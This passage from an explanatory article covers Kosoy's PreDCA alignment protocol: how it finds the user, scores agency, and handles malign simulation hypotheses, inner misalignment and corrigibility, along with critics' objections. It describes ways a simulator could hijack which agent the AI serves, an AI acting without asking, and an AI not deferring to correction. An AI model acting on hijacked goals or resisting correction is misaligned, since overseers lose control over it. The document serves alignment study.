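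The team implemented a toy version with a cartesian agent and very small, discrete priors over goals, policies and environments. Their article reports no accuracy figures. The toy program can go through every combination, but a real system would need efficient approximations over enormous spaces. It would also have to estimate K(U), which no program can calculate in general. A reply under carado's overview suggests that the AI could gradually improve its guesses, much as one can estimate how likely a mathematical statement is to be true before anyone proves it.

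Scoring the operator also requires choosing environments. If the team used the AI's current beliefs, an agent about to die would look incompetent whatever its policy. If they used a simplicity prior, agents that do well in extremely simple and unrealistic worlds would score highest. The utility functions are also a difficulty because they refer to the world model's internal states. If the model represents the world in an alien way, the goals that are simple in its terms may be strange.

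A commenter noticed a further problem with handing the inferred goals to a separate planner. In a simplified version of the example, the AI thinks there is a 60% chance that people want to spend their lives in a blissful coma. Inducing the coma is worth 100 if they want it and −100 if they don't, and leaving them alone is worth 0. Acting at once has an expected value of 20. Asking first has an expected value of 60 if the AI treats the answer as evidence about what people want. If it keeps evaluating outcomes by the original 60–40 mixture, asking is worth only 12, so the AI would act without asking. Kosoy's own specification avoids this by evaluating outcomes under each hypothesis about the world with the utility function the user has in that hypothesis.

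The three team members, Jeremy, Thomas and James, each ended by listing what they had changed their minds about. Jeremy and Thomas now saw inner misalignment, where learned parts of the system develop their own goals, as the main problem with the approach. They also thought the key difficulty in building it was identifying agents in a neural network's world model and replacing their policies. Kosoy's physicalism solves that in theory with the bridge transform, and Jeremy said he now understood much better why she had developed it. Thomas no longer expected systems like EfficientZero to reach human-level AI. James wanted more experiments on the definitions themselves, especially ones that carry over to neural networks, and was now more worried about choosing the right priors over goals and worlds.

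## How PreDCA uses g to find the user

Before an AI can work out what its user wants, it has to find the user. Suppose Mira starts an AI by typing a command at a keyboard. The AI writes replies on her screen and watches her through a camera, but nobody has told it that Mira exists, or where her body ends and the chair begins. PreDCA, as Kosoy outlined it in 2022, would have the AI look for her in every hypothesis it holds about the universe. The AI would use g to find the agents in each hypothesis, then pick Mira out from among them mainly by her causal position. She could have prevented the AI from existing, and she and the AI respond to each other faster and in more detail than the AI and anyone else do.

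No computer could go through every hypothesis this way. Kosoy intends the procedure to specify what the AI should aim for, and hopes a feasible algorithm can approximate it.

### Which programs are running

A hypothesis in Kosoy's physicalist theory covers both the physical world and the outputs of programs, because an AI can be unsure of a program's output, such as the billionth digit of pi, just as it can be unsure of the weather. Given a hypothesis, the bridge transform counts a program as running, roughly, if a different output would have made the physical world different. For example, one program turns what Mira sees and hears into movements of her fingers. If it had output "n" instead of "y", a different letter would have appeared on the screen, so the transform counts it as running.

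Martín Soto, who has summarized and critiqued PreDCA, argues that this test actually finds the programs whose outputs the universe contains information about. Suppose one program searches for a contradiction in a set of axioms, and another searches for a proof that there is none. If one succeeds, the other must fail. Suppose also that Mira's computer runs only the first program. If the second program's output were different, the first's would be too, and so would the world. The test therefore counts the second program as running, although no machine runs it. Soto doubts that Kosoy can fix this without substantial changes to the framework.

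He also asked her about a program that simulates a room in which a person gets an electric shock if a computer finds a contradiction. The program outputs only whether the person screams, so its output carries the same information as a plain search for a contradiction. Kosoy says that running the plain search doesn't bring a person into existence. A real or simulated person involves many other computations, such as everything the person does before the scream, and the plain search leaves no trace of those in the world. Soto accepted this answer. The quirk he had found remains, but the answer makes it fairly harmless for finding Mira, whose program leaves many traces.

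### Which of them are agents

The running programs include Mira's, the thermostat's and the computer clock's. The AI calculates each program's highest net agency score over all goals and treats the programs that score high as agents.

The score also helps to choose between different programs for the same person. Infinitely many programs fit everything Mira has done so far and differ only in what they would do in situations she has not faced. One of them might type as she does until 2040 and then press keys at random. PreDCA selects the program with the highest net agency score, which rules out this one. But a program that matches Mira so far and would play perfect chess if she took up the game might score higher than an accurate model of her. The bridge transform has to exclude such programs because nothing in Mira's brain computes perfect chess.

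Kosoy hopes the same combination will also determine the boundary between Mira and her environment. Mira's outputs might be the contractions of her muscles, or the signals that cross the surface of her brain or her cortex. Attaching sensors to her muscles would not resolve this, because the AI might learn to refer to the sensors instead of the muscles. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy admits she doesn't know how this would turn out for real people.

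Two programs with the same outward behaviour can still count as different agents. Kosoy's physicalist agents can run calculations on an outside computer, the "envelope", and their policies cover how they use it as well as how they act in the world. She compares this part of a policy to an agent's conscious thoughts. If Mira multiplies 23 by 47 and types 1,081, her keystrokes fit both a program that works through the multiplication and one that looks up the answer. An agent counts as present only if the calculations attributed to it physically take place, so what happens in Mira's brain can decide between the two programs. The physicalist g therefore depends on these calculations as well as on outward behaviour, whereas the cartesian g depends only on the policy. Kosoy thinks the requirement that the calculations take place is necessary but may be too weak, because it does not establish that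 the calculation causes what the agent observes.

An AI that served the most agentic thing it could find might not serve the user, or even a human. A strong chess program might have a higher net agency score than Mira, and so might evolution, if treated as a program that pursues reproduction.

### Who could have prevented the AI

An agent H is a precursor of the AI if H could have followed some policy that would have stopped the AI's source code from ever running. Mira passes this test because she could have chosen not to type the command. An agent that the AI builds later does not pass. Kosoy considers the test necessary because without it, the AI could create a new agent and make it the nominal user.

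Many things besides the user pass this test, because it requires only that some policy of theirs would have prevented the AI, however unlikely that policy was. Mira's parents pass, as does a cat that could have bitten through the power cable, and evolution passes easily. A chess program might also pass, if more interesting games would have kept Mira at the board all day.

The test can also miss Mira herself. Kosoy's theory is *infra-Bayesian*, meaning that a hypothesis can leave a question open without assigning probabilities to the possible answers. Her usual way of supposing that an agent acts differently works only if the hypothesis leaves the agent's action open. If a hypothesis implies that Mira starts the AI, adding "Mira does not start the AI" produces a contradiction, so the AI cannot recognise her as a precursor.

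Kosoy has several replies. Hypotheses that fix Mira's choice may need so many extra bits that they carry little weight. Other hypotheses may leave entirely open whether the AI ever exists. An infra-Bayesian AI plans for the worst case, and if that is a world where it doesn't exist, its choices make no difference there, so it can largely ignore the hypothesis. Mira's choice might also depend on what she expects the AI to do, and the theory can represent that dependence.

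She also suggests fixing this by applying the test to coarser versions of the hypothesis that leave more open and are not much longer to describe. For example, "Mira types some command at nine" allows for a command that doesn't start the AI. Kosoy still lists possible conceptual holes in the definition of a precursor among her main concerns about PreDCA.

### Malign simulation hypotheses

The most dangerous precursors may exist only in false hypotheses. In a malign simulation hypothesis, the AI is in a simulation run by an agent that wants to steer the AI. The simulator could have chosen not to run the simulation, so it passes the precursor test. If the AI identified the simulator as its user, the AI would pursue the simulator's goals in the real world.

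This can happen even if no such simulator exists. A simple universe whose inhabitants run simulations may take fewer bits to describe than our own. If the difference is 20 bits, a simplicity prior gives the simulation hypothesis about a million times as much weight. The AI can't rule out that hypothesis by observation if the simulation reproduces everything the AI sees.

Kosoy's first solution was a classifier that sorts precursors into benign, malign and irrelevant. It should label Mira and other humans benign, and the cat, evolution and earlier AIs irrelevant. A precursor that is clearly none of these counts as malign, and the AI discards any hypothesis that contains a malign precursor. The classifier could miss some malign precursors, as long as it caught at least one in most malign simulation hypotheses, weighted by probability.

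The classifier would use g, the penalties for using computing resources, a rough model of humans from neuroscience and whatever people know about other AIs. Raising the penalty for computing time raises g for an agent whose results only a long computation can match, but hardly changes it for an agent that a quick program can match. Measuring g at several penalty levels might therefore help distinguish a person from a chess program or a superintelligent simulator.

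Soto objects that a rough model of humans would not be enough, because the space of possible simulators is vast and some would closely resemble humans. Kosoy had no concrete plan for building the classifier, which requires knowledge from outside computer science, and she listed this as another main concern. She later came to think that PreDCA could work without a model of human cognition.

### The loop between Mira and the AI

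In Kosoy's first outline, the AI combined the utility functions of all its human precursors, which would include most people who ever lived and perhaps some earlier hominids. She then proposed using *mutual information*, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another, to pick out the user alone. Suppose the AI put ten random binary digits on the screen. Mira would see all of them, so the mutual information between the AI's action and her observations would be 10 bits. It would be 1 bit for a colleague who can make out only the first digit, and zero for a stranger in another city.

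The AI can apply the same measure in the other direction, from Mira's actions to its own observations, to work out how soon an agent could respond to it. Mira can respond within seconds. The stranger might respond an hour later, after Mira sends an email, and a being four light years away could not respond in less than eight years. To a first approximation, the user is the precursor that can respond to the AI soonest.

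The loop is weaker from Mira back to the AI, because a camera and a keyboard do not pick up every signal in her nerves. Kosoy therefore suggested fixing a time so short that only the user should be able to respond in it, then choosing the agent with the most mutual information. In a later version, every agent whose loop is tight enough counts as a user, and the AI discards any hypothesis with no user or more than one.

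g still matters here. An autocorrect program between the keyboard and the AI completes the loop faster than Mira does, and only its low agency score keeps it from being a user. If the threshold for agency is too low, the true hypothesis contains two users and the AI discards it. If the threshold is too high, Mira does not count as an agent, and the AI discards the truth for that reason instead. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* warns that designers must set the threshold correctly and keep other agents out of the room. Otherwise they risk an AI version of *The Fly*, the film in which a scientist steps into a teleporter with a fly and comes out merged with it.

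### A simulator in the user's place

Kosoy at first conceded that a malign simulation hypothesis might be "somehow cleverly arranged" to make the simulator the user. Soto described how the simulator could do this by making tiny changes to the simulation that depend on its own behaviour, and by slowing the simulation down to see the AI's outputs before the simulated Mira does. The simulator's loop with the AI would then be tighter than Mira's.

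Under the later rule, this would produce two users, so the AI would discard the hypothesis. Soto asked whether the simulator could also loosen the loop between Mira and the AI until she no longer counted as a user. Kosoy replied that the simulation has to match what the AI observes, or the AI will reject it as false. The simulation therefore has to compute how the AI and Mira respond to each other. A simulator might add tiny delays that the AI could not notice, but these would be too small to push Mira over the threshold.

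Kosoy was more worried about a simulation that used little compute, in which Mira was detailed enough to fool the AI but too crude to count as an agent. The simulator would then be the only user. Kosoy suggested that the definition of an agent might have to include coarsely simulated ones, or that any simulation good enough to fool the AI might contain an agent with nearly the same goals as Mira. She left both possibilities for later mathematical work.

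She also has a more ambitious argument that would make the classifier unnecessary. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who start from the same prior cannot disagree once each knows the other's opinion, knows that the other knows it, and so on. Kosoy conjectures that two physicalist agents will likewise reach similar beliefs if they live in the same universe, start from similar priors and share most of their evidence. Suppose the AI suspects that someone is simulating it. The simulation must include Mira, because the AI watches her closely. If Mira is a physicalist agent too, she expects to experience any simulation that runs her program, so she should find this one about as likely as the AI does. A hypothesis could then mislead the AI only if Mira, given the same evidence and the AI's reasoning ability, would believe it too.

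Nobody has proved this conjecture. Kosoy notes that it may hold only for agents with similar utility functions, which could make the argument circular, since the AI is supposed to get its utility function from Mira. It is also unclear whether people are physicalist agents, and how close their priors are to any prior that designers would give an AI. With enough evidence the difference in priors might stop mattering, but the AI could make an irreversible mistake before then.

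### What Mira wanted before the AI

Once the AI has found Mira, it infers her utility function from her program and pursues it. The AI considers only Mira as she was before it began to affect her, so it gains nothing by turning her into someone easier to please. The mutual information measure marks when the AI's influence begins. The AI can still use more than what Mira actually did before then, because her program also determines what she would have done in situations she never faced.

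One reader worried that evidence of the past could be erased or faked. PreDCA has the AI infer Mira's past from its model of the whole physical world, and Soto expects that tampering would leave traces that a capable enough AI could find. The reader asked whether enough traces would always remain, since blowing up many things at once might destroy more evidence than anyone could recover. Soto answered that an AI with such a poor picture of the world would probably be too incompetent to be dangerous. That doesn't seem to follow, because an AI could know little about Mira's past and still be very good at predicting and controlling the present.

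Kosoy's remaining concern is that PreDCA is not *corrigible*, meaning the AI doesn't defer to people who want to correct it. Once it is confident it has found Mira and knows what she wants, it will obey her order to stop only as far as the utility function it inferred for her favours obeying. If the inference is wrong, her objection may come too late. Kosoy thinks good tools for inspecting the AI's reasoning would reduce this risk. She also doubts that anyone has defined corrigibility well enough to say what solving it would mean.

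### Flawed search

Kosoy argues that PreDCA also deals with inner misalignment. The AI she has in mind learns hypotheses and then calculates its policy from them. She suspects the calculation cannot produce a new agent with its own goals, because it involves no learning. Any such agent would then have to be part of a hypothesis, and a plausible physicalist hypothesis that contained one would look like a malign simulation hypothesis.

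Several readers objected that a real AI can't examine every hypothesis and has to use shortcuts in its search. The search procedure might come to contain something that steers which hypotheses the AI adopts, without being part of any one hypothesis. One critic concluded that PreDCA assumes an ideal learning theory and then solves a special problem that its design creates.

Kosoy answers that the AI would use an algorithm for which there is a proof, or at least a well-supported conjecture, that it converges to the correct hypothesis with high probability. Researchers have such proofs for simpler methods like support vector machines, which learn to sort examples into classes. She believes that deep learning has guarantees too, but nobody knows what they are, so researchers must either discover and adapt them or find a different algorithm. Soto points out that the variety of possible attacks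 is enormous. Kosoy replies that this is also true in cryptography, where some protocols are still secure against all attacks under stated assumptions.

A guarantee of this kind would answer the critics, but PreDCA does not provide one. It specifies what the AI should do once it has correct hypotheses, and Kosoy has not yet found an algorithm that would let the AI reach them safely.

### From PreDCA to Computational Superimitation

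By 2023 Kosoy had renamed PreDCA to Physicalist Superimitation, and she later renamed it Computational Superimitation. *Superimitation* means taking another agent's policy and pursuing the same goals significantly better. In the new version, the AI finds all the agents in each hypothesis, identifies the user by the tight causal loop in the AI's early history, and discards the hypothesis if it finds no user or more than one. The new version relies on the agreement conjecture instead of a classifier for malign precursors, and it no longer tests for precursors as a separate step.

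g kept its place. ADAM, the 2023 version of g, is the basis of the agent detector and of the method for inferring the user's utility function. Kosoy had not decided whether to treat the user as a cartesian or a physicalist agent. The physicalist option had an awkward consequence, because agents in her theory could not assign negative value to running a program. If Mira wanted a simulation of someone in pain never to run, the AI could not represent that wish. Kosoy considered this by far the biggest problem with the framework. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) gives new definitions that remove the restriction, and she calls the solution seemingly satisfactory.

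The protocol was still informal in 2023. Kosoy planned to develop it into a toy model with unrealistic assumptions, then a more realistic model, and finally a working system, but she gave priority to the general theory of agents. She has since called Physicalist Superimitation her best guess about how to create aligned AI. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a request for money to hire a third researcher for her group, describes it more cautiously as one candidate approach. The request raised no money. Recent papers by Kosoy and her collaborators are mostly about learning theory, and one of them is about learners that may give several answers at once.
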